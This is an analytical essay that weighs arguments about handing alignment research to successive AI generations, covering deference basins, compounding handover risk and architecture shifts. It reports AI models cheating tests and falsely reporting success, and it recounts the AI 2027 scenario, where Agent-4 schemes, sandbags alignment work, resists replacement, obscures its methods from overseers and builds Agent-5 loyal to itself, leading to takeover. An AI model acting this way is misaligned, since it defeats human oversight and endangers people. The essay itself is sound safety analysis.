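Strategic judgement matters because no option is always cautious. Waiting allows more time for safety work, but it could leave the AIs too weak to deal with an outside danger. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that the AIs may sometimes reduce the total risk by building a successor whose alignment they are less sure of.

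Greenblatt and Stastny suggest aiming for AIs that would do the job about as well as a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers". Such researchers disagree about almost everything important, but Greenblatt and Stastny think this is less of a problem than it seems. They name four people with very different views, including Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the race to superintelligence, and say that judgement as good as any one of theirs would probably be enough. They think errors on difficult questions might make the work five times slower without making it much more dangerous. That seems optimistic, since these people disagree about whether anyone should build the next system at all, and the AIs would face that decision.

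Testing for these qualities is also hard, because after handover, thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies might work for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest trying the AIs on problems in a field that humans already understand well, such as string theory, after removing the known answers from the training data. Developers could also see whether the AIs can reproduce unpublished alignment research. Or they could deliberately weaken the human oversight in training, then measure how much worse the AI behaves on tasks that only better oversight can judge. This would give some idea of how far good behaviour extends beyond what people can check.

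Even so, experts might need many months to evaluate a single large project, and Greenblatt and Stastny expect the testing to be "a huge mess" if a developer has only a few months for all of it. An author of *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a scenario in which AIs eventually take over much of this work, agreed with a critic that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Companies should solve part of the problem anyway, because customers will pay for AIs that do useful work well. But companies have much less reason to pay for wisdom about questions that take years to settle. A scheming AI could also please customers as well as an honest one.

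### The deference-goodness tax

Staying in the basin takes research that AIs could otherwise spend on becoming more capable. Greenblatt and Stastny call the cost the *deference-goodness tax*, which is the ratio

research effort needed to stay in the basin at a given level of ability ÷ research effort needed to reach that level

They measure effort mainly in computing power, both for running the AI researchers and for their experiments. If reaching a level of ability takes 10 units of research and staying in the basin takes 5, the tax is 50%. If staying in the basin takes 100 units, the tax is 1,000%.

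The tax determines how much lead time the AIs need. Suppose 10 units of research take two months without the tax. A 50% tax adds one month, and a 1,000% tax adds 20 months. A developer would need a lead that long over an equally fast competitor without the tax, unless its AIs found a way to gain more time.

Greenblatt and Stastny don't know how high the tax will be. It could be close to zero if someone found an alignment method before handover that worked on all later systems. They expect it to become small eventually, partly because AIs will supply a great deal of thinking, and extra thinking, as opposed to extra computing power, probably helps safety research more than capabilities research. The AIs could also lower the tax by accepting more risk.

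The AIs may not know the right rate either. If they have no good test of whether a successor is wise enough, they will have to guess how much work is needed, and overconfident AIs would stop too soon. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about unnoticed errors applies here too.

### The estimate of over 90%

Greenblatt and Stastny put the chance that the AIs successfully manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as one month. They write the figure with a question mark, give no calculation for it, and say they are very uncertain how anyone would estimate such a chance properly.

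A good start is hard to achieve. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reports that Greenblatt and Larsen's plan assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. Even then, they say, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. This is compatible with handover being likely to succeed after a good start. If the chance of a good start were 40%, and handover then succeeded 90% of the time, the overall chance of success by this route would be 36%.

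If both estimates are about right, most of the danger comes from failing to get the first AIs into the basin, and much less from what they do once they are in it. That would be a strong reason to work on aligning the first AI research systems, which supports the weak conclusion. It supports the strong conclusion less, because people would struggle to get those systems into the basin.

Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works and how hard it is to enter. They find it more plausible that the basin is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist. Without a basin, people could still hand over other tasks, but they could not count on each generation of AIs to align the next. They would need another approach, such as pausing for several decades or switching to digital copies of human minds.

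Little evidence exists to settle the matter. Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, expected a similar basin around it. But in Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview, Harms notes that essentially no empirical work has followed, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers.

### The problems that early tests may never show

Engineers usually improve a design by testing it, finding faults and fixing them. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that the basin is an abstract description of this process, and that with AI, engineers will run out of faults they can detect before they get to the worst ones.

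Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only on a lake. Those tests let the builder find and fix leaks and drag, but predicting how the ship will do at sea still requires a good theory of waves, rust and stress. The equivalent of the storm for an AI comes after it has run perhaps ten large research projects, learned from them, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Tests on an AI that has done none of this may be little help in predicting how it will behave afterwards.

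His examples of hidden flaws come from human psychology. A person may keep up a habit that pleases their parents until they examine it and find no reason to continue. An AI might follow some of its rules in the same way. Or it might defer to humans only where it believes they know more than it does, so its deference would fade as it learned, with no change in its underlying goals. Both AIs would pass their early tests. When a fault appears, the easiest remedy is to train the AI on examples of it, which may remove the cause or only teach the AI to pass the test.

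An AI with good intentions might not know about such flaws either. Like its makers, it would be guessing about its own future.

One reader of the essay asked why an AI could not notice such a change as it began and warn people. Gillen agreed that this could happen, especially if the change was gradual, but thought that an AI would usually change its mind quickly once it considered the right question. Readers pointed out that people often leave a religion in stages. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to win back a doubter and sometimes succeeds.

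Another reader argued that a capable AI would increasingly correct itself by gathering evidence about what people want and updating its beliefs. Gillen answered that such an AI would eventually stop accepting corrections, once it was confident that its own understanding of what people want was more accurate than their instructions. The reader thought that would be reasonable. Gillen seems to have the stronger argument, because corrigibility is meant to let people fix design mistakes, including mistakes in how the AI interprets evidence about what they want. An AI with that flaw could become confident in the wrong conclusion and stop accepting corrections.

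Greenblatt and Stastny's approach depends on the assumption that ordinary changes over time, without scheming or sabotage, are unlikely to make well-designed tests highly misleading. Gillen rejects this assumption. Greenblatt and Larsen do recognise in their plan that an AI that kept learning on the job could drift, or even begin to scheme. Their remedies are to make tests as similar as possible to the real work, never train against some of the tests, and prefer methods that there is good reason to expect to work. Gillen agrees that catching more problems improves the odds, but expects the benefit to level off quickly.

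Gillen himself concludes that this way of building AI is almost certain to fail. He reached this conclusion by imagining many designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong, and judging how plausible each one was. He acknowledges that this exercise can give too much weight to far-fetched flaws. It provides good evidence that hidden flaws are possible but little evidence of how common they would be, so his near-certainty is no better founded than the 90%. Better evidence would come from letting fairly weak AIs retrain and redesign themselves over many generations, and measuring whether their alignment improves or decays. Sonnet 5's work on an unfinished Opus 4.8 covered one small step of this kind.

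### Would the basin survive an architecture shift?

The basin depends on both what an AI wants and what it can do. An architecture shift should not change what the AI wants, since an AI that wants its successor to be corrigible has no reason to stop wanting this when the successor has a different design. The shift is more likely to weaken the AI's ability to make its successor corrigible, because much of its knowledge of how to train and test AIs would come from language models.

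In the made-up scoring system above, a shift could add 25 extra points of flaws at once, taking the score from 10 to 35, past the edge at 30. It could also make repairs harder. If each generation could remove only 10% of the flaws it inherited, the score would rise gradually from 10 and pass 30 after eleven generations, though no single step would look alarming.

A shift would probably also raise the deference-goodness tax, because developers tend to adopt a new design when it is more efficient. In the earlier example, ability took 10 units of research and staying in the basin took 5, a tax of 50%. If a new design reaches the same ability with 2 units, the tax rises to 250%, even though the safety work is no harder. If the AIs also have to redo much of their safety research, so that it takes 20 units, the tax is 1,000%. If 10 units take two months, the new design would reach that ability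 in about 12 days, but the safety work would take four months. An estimate based on one month of lead time could then be much too optimistic.

Greenblatt and Stastny say very little about a change in architecture. They remark only that if earlier AIs built the circuits of later ones by hand, developers would need quite different methods to give the new systems particular abilities. Most of the tests they propose are behavioural, so developers could probably still use them on a new design.

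However, trusted AIs would have some control over whether and when the shift happened. They could keep the old design until they understood the new one, or look for a design that was easier to inspect. The basin is therefore more likely to survive a shift that the AIs choose and prepare for than one forced on them by a competitor or an unexpected discovery.

Gillen describes a good outcome along these lines, in which the engineers or their AIs realise that they cannot find and fix flaws well enough, and push for a pause and for research into more legible architectures. With such an architecture, people could identify an AI's real beliefs and desires and work out how they would change as it learned. The early AIs would help mainly by recognising the limits of their own methods, and the architecture shift would make later systems safer. This outcome would also require a developer that listened,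 and Greenblatt and Stastny warn that a company might ignore its AIs' advice to slow down, or order them to go nearly as fast as possible.

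## Wentworth and Clymer on whether each AI generation inherits an unsolved problem

An AI could be honest, corrigible and free of the hidden flaws that worry Gillen, and still get alignment research wrong. If nobody noticed the mistake, its successor would inherit an unsolved alignment problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this is much of the danger in delegating alignment to AIs. Josh Clymer, another safety researcher, thinks the danger is manageable as long as each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one.

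### Work that looks right and is wrong

Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) begins with a deliberately simple picture in which an AI of roughly human ability, able to speed up research a great deal, is followed by superintelligence. Wentworth expects the superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people have first solved some hard technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. Wentworth thinks the early AI is unlikely to cause the catastrophe itself, so what matters most is whether it solves the alignment of the superintelligence.

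In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks an early AI, which isn't scheming, how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", which looks fine at first glance but doesn't work. The team can't test the proposal on a superintelligence, because a failed test could be fatal, and it has experience only with much weaker systems. The team concludes that it has solved the problem, and the company goes ahead.

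Wentworth doubts that the obvious precautions would help much. The team could ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers are easier to find than a real solution. Evidence that the AI isn't scheming would not show that its answer was correct. Someone might devise a test to separate real solutions from slop, but tests in a poorly understood field often fail to measure what their designers intended. And even if the solution was correct, a large organisation might implement a simplified version that no longer worked.

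Current AIs do produce slop. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes AIs that barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI companies' reports on their own models, which found that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

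People can still catch most errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an AI that writes a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

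However, an AI that cuts corners when nobody can check its work is misaligned, on the definition of alignment used here. Premise 3 assumes aligned AIs that would make a real effort, so some of Wentworth's argument is about how hard it is to get aligned AI researchers in the first place. The rest is about AIs that try hard and make honest mistakes, and it directly challenges premise 3. Nobody has measured how much of the slop would disappear if the AIs were aligned.

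Wentworth then allows for more than two stages. The last generation before superintelligence has to solve superintelligence's alignment problems. The generation before that must make its successor safe and get it to really solve those problems. The same demand applies back to the first AI researchers and the people who build them. A harmless but mediocre generation would make this process fail, because it would pass a faulty solution to a system powerful enough for the faults to matter.

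### Clymer's reply: no generation has to make a big leap

Clymer's essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Clymer reads it, the book's main argument is that training AIs on tasks people can grade, in situations where the AIs can't do much harm, gives no assurance about AIs with far more ability and power. Clymer agrees that a leap from one to the other would be dangerous. But he thinks no generation has to make that leap, because each one only has to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, so its problem need not be much harder than the previous generation's.

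One objection is that many small steps still add up to a big one. Clymer replies that as AIs take on more complicated work, humans find it harder to evaluate, but the AIs also do more of the work of evaluating each other. His example is superintelligences building Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy. No human could check that work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could, and a still weaker one would have checked that superintelligence. Humans need to align only the first system in the series, which need not be much smarter than they are.

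Clymer describes one way this could start. Developers train an AI on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and check that it reliably follows instructions. They then ask it to build an AI that they can trust with 24-month tasks. This works only if building a trustworthy 24-month AI is a 12-month task. The new AI then builds one that is trustworthy in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy, and the process continues. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following". It resembles Greenblatt and Stastny's basin of good deference but is easier to enter, because the first AI only has to follow instructions reliably on long research projects.

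But how could a 12-month AI train a 24-month one? Clymer suggests two methods:

- Many copies of the 12-month AI could work together to mark the work of a single 24-month AI.
- The 12-month AI could collect hard forecasting questions from historical records and keep the answers to itself. It could then mark answers to questions that it could not have answered unaided.

The second method is clever, but it needs known answers to check against. Past events can provide these for forecasting, but not for the most important question here, which is whether a new AI will stay aligned once it is powerful.

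The first method assumes that a large amount of labour can make up for a lack of insight. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt this. A giant team of ordinary people doing small paid tasks online probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the job split into many parts and AIs debating the considerations for them. The gap between a 12-month AI and a 24-month AI is much narrower than the gap between that team and string theorists, so the method may well work there, but it becomes less plausible as the gap widens.

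Some critics of the essay replied that more capable AIs bring different kinds of problems as well as harder versions of the old ones. An overseer that has learned not to make up facts is a better overseer in general, but this does little to help it correct flattery in another model. Chen and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic can't settle this, because they covered only faults that benchmarks or automated audits could measure.

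Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment, and that an AI smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust unless alignment had already been solved. Clymer thinks AIs that can be trusted with one-year projects would be enough. He argues that thousands of them could together be smarter than any genius, and he sees no reason why 1,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about trust, but it doesn't show that the copies would find a solution or know when they had one.

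### Can AIs learn what their teachers don't know?

People want AIs to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it well enough themselves. Yudkowsky and Wentworth infer that any AI these people train will repeat their errors or learn to please them. Clymer summarises this argument as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Yudkowsky illustrates it with a foundation that is badly wrong about when powerful AI will arrive. Whenever it holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone reassuring. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure the foundation too.

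Clymer responds that the graders should reward good reasoning instead of correct conclusions. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), he calls this "training for truth-seeking". Developers would give AIs research questions and score them on criteria such as how they change their minds in response to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. The questions should be ones on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could train several AIs in slightly different ways, have them research and debate an important question for the equivalent of many months, and take their combined answer.

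He compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide a sliding stone by brushing the ice in front of it. Graders can similarly guide an AI without knowing the right answer, provided they can recognise when it is improving its beliefs. Developers could test the method by leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data and seeing whether the AIs made superhuman forecasts or rediscovered key results in major fields.

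This reply answers the simplest form of the charge. A teacher can often recognise careful reasoning on a question without knowing the answer, and some students overtake their teachers. But careful reasoning is a less reliable guide in a field where careful experts disagree, and Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good. The foundation's judges might also mistake reassuring reasoning for careful reasoning.

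Clymer requires that the AIs not start out badly misaligned and that they stay aligned as their research becomes more complex. To meet the second condition, he imagines a varied population of AIs that watch each other for signs of change and fix what they find, or tell humans when they can't. He admits that the first condition is the method's main weakness. An AI that simply wanted human approval would look like a truth-seeker in training, but would stop behaving like one when the truth no longer won approval.

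His standard is whether the AIs do better than humans would. He argues that if they are about as earnest as the researchers they replace, the situation is no worse than if humans did the research, and that humans would probably succeed given a very long time. One critic replied that most groups of people, if they worked on alignment for long enough, would eventually decide to do something else. People change course in familiar ways, as when a lawyer becomes a monk, but AIs might change in stranger ways, with goals that were neither clearly aligned nor clearly hostile. Wentworth would also question the standard, since he thinks people are bad at science in fields they don't already understand.

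### Judging the work or judging the worker

Carlsmith's distinction between *output-focused* and *process-focused* evaluation helps locate the disagreement. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could read it and check its claims, which is output-focused evaluation. They could also look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused evaluation.

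Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because an ordinary person would struggle to invent such a story. A superintelligence could invent one easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

Wentworth argues that evaluating AI by its output will fail, and that the evidence people are likely to have about its process, such as a finding that the AI isn't scheming, doesn't make up for this. Clymer also expects humans to lose the ability to judge the output, but he relies on judging the process, first by how an AI reasons and later by whether the AI that trained it was trustworthy. They therefore disagree mainly about how much an AI's behaviour on problems people can check reveals about its behaviour on problems they can't.

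Experiments could provide some evidence on this. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1, see how well it does on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. Carlsmith thinks a great deal of this kind of work could be very informative. He adds that it fails if the AI is scheming, because a schemer could do well at every level people can grade and badly at the next.

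This also matters more for some types of research than for others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a test score. What he calls "normal science" relies on experiments or mathematics, and people have a good record of judging it. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record is much weaker. Conceptual alignment research includes working out what could go wrong with a future system and judging whether the evidence for its safety is good enough.

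Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that aligning the first AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances, and that a huge amount of experimental work will mostly be enough. If he is right, Wentworth's objection is weaker against the first step than against later ones, where mistakes are harder to catch and the systems are more dangerous.

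So far, people have had little need to rely on process alone. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) points out that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Some transcripts were long enough that another model's help was useful, but nothing in them was fundamentally beyond human oversight. The good behaviour of those models is therefore only weak evidence for Clymer's view. The lack of a disaster isn't much evidence against Wentworth's view either, since he expects the danger to come later.

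### Greenblatt and Wentworth on a change of paradigm

Greenblatt and Wentworth discussed the same question in an online exchange that directly addressed paradigm shifts. They used "paradigm" to mean both a way of doing safety research and a way of building AI.

Wentworth called it extremely obvious that safety research would go through a paradigm shift before superintelligence. He thought humans would have to understand a lot about what carries over to a new paradigm, even if AIs took over most of the research before the shift, because otherwise humans couldn't tell whether the AIs' research would carry over. He considered research that looked good but applied only to the old paradigm a very plausible way for everyone to die.

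Greenblatt replied that humans might not have to recognise good research of this kind. They could examine an AI's judgement and taste in other ways and hand over if these were good enough. The AIs might then choose some route other than alignment research. Wentworth rejected this process-focused case for handover. He said that to hand over safely, people would have to be able to tell real work from slop and ensure that an AI's descendants stayed aligned, and that anyone who could do both would already have solved the core of aligning superintelligence.

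Greenblatt then asked whether the same would be true of a handover to aliens, or to another group of humans. Wentworth said that aliens would kill everyone through slop, but that with humans it would depend on the details. His answer about humans is a significant concession, because if some humans could safely take over the work before anyone had solved alignment, then a full solution isn't always necessary, and safety depends on how well people understand whoever takes over. Greenblatt can then argue that extensive testing could help people understand an AI well enough. Wentworth can answer that testing is a poor substitute for what people have with other humans, which is a lifetime of experience with them and being human themselves.

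They also disagreed about how much current methods could reduce the risk of handing over to a superintelligence. Greenblatt thought that using these methods carefully and laboriously, with a lot of experimentation, could reduce it to perhaps 25%, and he could imagine being persuaded that it was considerably lower. Wentworth found this hard to imagine. He asked whether "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet, would still run neural networks or reason in human language, and he couldn't think of any current alignment technique that would plausibly work on them.

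Greenblatt agreed that computers of that size would very likely use something totally different, but he thought people might first reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up machine learning. He added that they could also choose to stay with deep learning so that their safety tools kept working, even if another design was more competitive. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this by turning down every chance to switch, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would.

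Greenblatt gave no calculation for the 25%, and a 25% chance of losing control would still be terrible. The figure also depends on existing methods still applying. Greenblatt expected that new paradigms would probably arrive before AI became wildly superhuman, if only because AIs would be doing so much research. His estimate is therefore little help in judging an architecture shift, except as a reason that delaying one might be worthwhile.

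### How the risk adds up over a chain

If AIs hand over to successors several times, the overall risk depends heavily on whether each handover is safer or more dangerous than the last. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the first handover fails, *r*₂ the chance that the second fails if the first succeeded, and so on up to *r*ₙ. The chance that they all succeed is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

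Each risk is conditional on the earlier handovers succeeding, so the formula doesn't require the handovers to be independent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use a similar product in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to find how many steps give a chain of AI overseers the best chance of success.

The following illustration uses invented risks for six handovers:

| Risk at each handover | Chance that all six succeed |
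| --- | --- |
| 2% every time | 89% |
| 10% at first, then half as much each time | 82% |
| 1% at first, then twice as much each time | 49% |
| 2% five times, and 30% once, at an architecture shift | 63% |

The chain that begins with a 1% risk looks safest at the start but ends up the most dangerous. A seventh handover would carry a 64% risk and bring the overall chance of success down to 18%. When the risk starts at 10% and keeps halving, the chance of success never falls below 81%, however many handovers follow. A good record over the first two or three handovers would therefore be less reassuring than it seemed, unless there was also reason to think the risk was falling.

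Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that every move to a more dangerous set of situations is a new "try" that people again have to get right the first time. But an early success is some evidence that the approach works, and a powerful AI that people have made safe can help a lot with the next try.

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), Clymer, Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal examine a related worry about Clymer's proposal. They consider the hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with the same imperfect tests. Each round of selection removes only the misalignment that the tests can detect, so hidden misalignment could build up. The three conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for the language-model agents of the time, but that it is too early to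 say whether it will hold for more powerful ones.

They give reasons why drift might get worse. Models may become better at hiding misalignment, and more training and longer memories will give them more opportunities to change. There are also reasons why drift might get better. AIs will put more work into preventing it, and developers will catch and remove the fastest-drifting systems first.

A simple simulation shows this last effect. It starts with 10,000 aligned agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Misalignment would be detectable in some agents but not in others. The simulation removes the detectable misaligned agents and replaces them with aligned ones whose traits come from the current population. Drift slows over time because the agents that drift quickly mostly disappear. But if very few of the initial agents are slow to drift, undetectable misalignment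 builds up before selection has much effect.

The simulation leaves out a great deal, but it suggests that the risk per handover could fall if developers can find stable systems early and detect most of the unstable ones. An architecture shift would weaken this protection, because the stability developers selected for in one design might not carry over to another.

### Why an architecture shift may not be a small step

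Dividing a shift into smaller steps makes it much safer only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. If the AIs divide the shift with a 30% risk into smaller steps, and the risk of each step shrinks only in proportion to its size, the chance of success rises from 70% to at most 74%, however many steps there are. If they can instead divide it into five steps with a 2% risk each, the chance is 90%. Clymer's reply therefore requires each step to be small enough for the current AIs to handle with methods they already understand.

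Clymer gives several reasons to expect this, and they apply best when the successor resembles the AI that made it. First, an AI might be able to reuse the recipe that people used to align it. Language models learn the idea of following instructions from human writing in pre-training, so Clymer thinks relatively little further training is needed to bring out the behaviour. A system that learned in some other way might not have that idea. Second, AIs may find it easier than humans to interpret an AI's internal workings because they might "think" in the same language, though this might not hold after an architecture shift.

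Oversight labour may not grow fast enough either. Before an architecture shift, each somewhat better AI provides somewhat better overseers for the next. If the new design is much more capable with the same computing power, all of its overseers will still be of the old design. They could outnumber it, but successful oversight would then depend on whether many weaker AIs can evaluate a stronger one.

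Evidence from earlier handovers would also lose some of its value. Bowkis and colleagues warned that several reassuring results may share one mistaken assumption, and a shift could make a sound assumption mistaken. If a theory of how AI agents behave were right about language models but wrong about their replacement, every paper that relied on it would become unreliable at the same time.

Wentworth goes further and expects most current alignment work to fail even across fairly minor changes. He imagines a language model that has the same architecture as today's and also reasons in text, but at such length that its reasoning resembles the written record of a whole society. No human could review that record, and summarizing it accurately would be a difficult research problem. Somewhere in it, part of the society would probably be discussing deception, even if the system as a whole was well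 aligned. The text might also be a poor guide to what the system would do, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty and have quite different effects.

This example shows that an architecture's name is a poor guide to how big a step is. Some changes of architecture may also be easier than they sound. In the exchange with Wentworth, Greenblatt observed that AI research mostly advances through separate improvements to data, network components, training procedures and hardware. Even a larger change such as the Mamba design, which replaces a central part of the standard language model, can keep many of the existing components. Wentworth replied that this holds only in fields that have already solved their hard central problem, and he doesn't think alignment is one of them.

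If the new design can keep many of the old parts, aligned AIs could replace the others one at a time and test each hybrid before going on. Five replacements, each with a 2% chance of failure, plus the five ordinary handovers from the table, would give an 82% chance of overall success, compared with 63% if the AIs made the shift all at once. This would take longer, and it would work only if the hybrids were useful and showed the same problems as the finished system. Some designs might not work until every part was in place.

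The 63% may also be too high, because the risk might not return to 2% immediately after the shift. The new system would do the research for the next handover, and people would have little experience of how it behaved on work they couldn't check. Suppose the shift is the third of the six handovers, and the risk then halves each time, from 30% to 15%, 7.5% and 3.75%. The chance that all six succeed is then about 51%. Those odds would improve if the old systems stayed in charge of research until they understood the new one.

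## AI 2027: a successor aligned to the AI that built it

Keeping the old systems in charge during an architecture shift helps only if those systems are aligned with what people want. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a shift could go if they aren't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and three co-authors wrote it as a month-by-month story of AI progress, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and one of its AIs designs a successor that serves that AI instead of the company.

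To write the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to decide who designs each system, what changes, and how one system's goals reach the next. General arguments tend to leave these details vague. The result is a worked example of *path dependence*, in which early flaws or choices fix what comes later, but it isn't evidence that the events in the scenario will happen.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

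OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow a written specification (the "Spec") of goals, rules and principles. The researchers can't check whether a model has really adopted the Spec. They can only say that the model seems to be following it so far.

| System | Date in the scenario | Who does the research | Main change in design or training | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Humans | A larger model, especially good at AI research | Seems to follow the Spec, but often flatters |
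| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Humans, helped by Agent-1 | Keeps learning, with new weights every day | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Humans and thousands of copies of Agent-2 | Thinks and remembers without using text | Misaligned, but not scheming |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Mostly copies of Agent-3 | Learns from much less data | Scheming |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Agent-4 | Much of the network rewritten as program code | Aligned to Agent-4 |

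The first important design change comes with Agent-3. When a language model reasons in text, it passes information from one step to the next through a *token*, a word or part of a word. If it chooses among 100,000 tokens, each one carries only about 17 bits. Agent-3 instead feeds its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, straight back into itself, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese". It lets the model think for longer, but people can no longer read its reasoning. They have to ask the model for a summary or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools.

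Agent-2, which is mostly aligned, helps to invent neuralese. This is awkward for premise 3, because a fairly trustworthy AI contributes to a design that later makes misalignment hard to see. OpenBrain wants speed, and Agent-2 does the work it is given. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that people will notice misalignment much more easily if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, and that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

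OpenBrain then follows the plan that Leike and Sutskever set out in 2023: align a model that can speed up alignment research, check it, and use it to align the next one. The first step partly works. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone, but it aims for results that look good to OpenBrain, which are not always good. The check is inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour is consistent both with having adopted the Spec and with biding its time, but OpenBrain uses it to align the next model anyway.

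Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and is trained much more on long, difficult tasks. Agent-3 "sort of" tries to align Agent-4 to the Spec. Agent-3 fails for the same reasons the humans did. It can't tell success from failure well enough, and the people in charge don't want to give up performance for safety. No AI has sabotaged anything at this point. The failure is similar to the one Wentworth describes, in which poor alignment work passes from one generation to the next.

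Training rewards Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at its tasks, and Agent-4 ends up with a messy set of drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. By now it is a better AI researcher than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed.

### How Agent-4 makes Agent-5 its own

Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, but it doesn't try to escape. Lifland explained why in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. If Agent-4 stays, it has OpenBrain's computing power and its managers' growing trust, and it gets to design the next system.

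Agent-4 does most of its work well, but it holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve alignment, and on any research that would lead to its replacement by a system with other goals. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been using some of their ability to do the work badly. Detectors trained to recognise thoughts about deception also go off. None of this is conclusive. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and OpenBrain has already put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity.

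The story splits in two here. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes.

Agent-4 now faces the problem its makers had. *Successor alignment*, by elifland (Lifland's username) and niplav, defines it as the problem AIs must solve to build more capable successors that are aligned to the AIs that built them. Agent-4 begins knowing little more than the humans do about how AI goals work, but it has the advantage of labour. Its copies now run at 60 times human speed, so each one gets five years of working time in a month.

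The difficulty is partly philosophical, because Agent-4's drives conflict and it can't easily tell which are its real goals and which are habits it would rather lose. It postpones the question by building Agent-5 around one aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4, which means gathering power and removing threats.

The technical part is an ambitious version of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Agent-4 runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks until it understands them. It extracts the algorithms those networks have learned and finds simpler, more efficient ones. Then it works out which of its methods still work on larger networks and applies them to itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose this route because it takes a great deal of thought and relatively little computing power, and Agent-4 has much more thought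 to spare than computing power.

The product, Agent-5, is between a neural network and an ordinary computer program, and much of it is readable though extremely long code. *AI 2027* calls it "arguably a completely new paradigm". Human safety researchers would be delighted to have the methods that produced it, but Agent-4 makes its explanations more confusing than necessary because people could use those methods to align Agent-4.

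After this, nobody can correct the error. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to monitor Agent-5, Agent-4 supports it, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-5 and a misaligned Chinese AI later design a new system that combines their goals, and in 2030 that system kills nearly everyone.

In AI 2027, goals pass from one system to another in two ways. Agent-4 inherits Agent-3's flaws because OpenBrain copies Agent-3 and continues training it, though nobody intends the flaws to carry over. Agent-5 gets Agent-4's goals because Agent-4 works hard to put them there. A completely new architecture might well interrupt the first process, since there would be no model to copy, but it does not interrupt the second. An architecture shift is therefore a chance to start again only if the flawed system isn't designing the successor.

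Agent-4's success in aligning its successor is the least supported step. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the problem difficult and simply state that Agent-4 can solve it. But if that is plausible, it is also plausible that equally capable AIs with good aims could align a successor in a couple of months. The race ending is frightening partly because it assumes the more hopeful half of premise 3.

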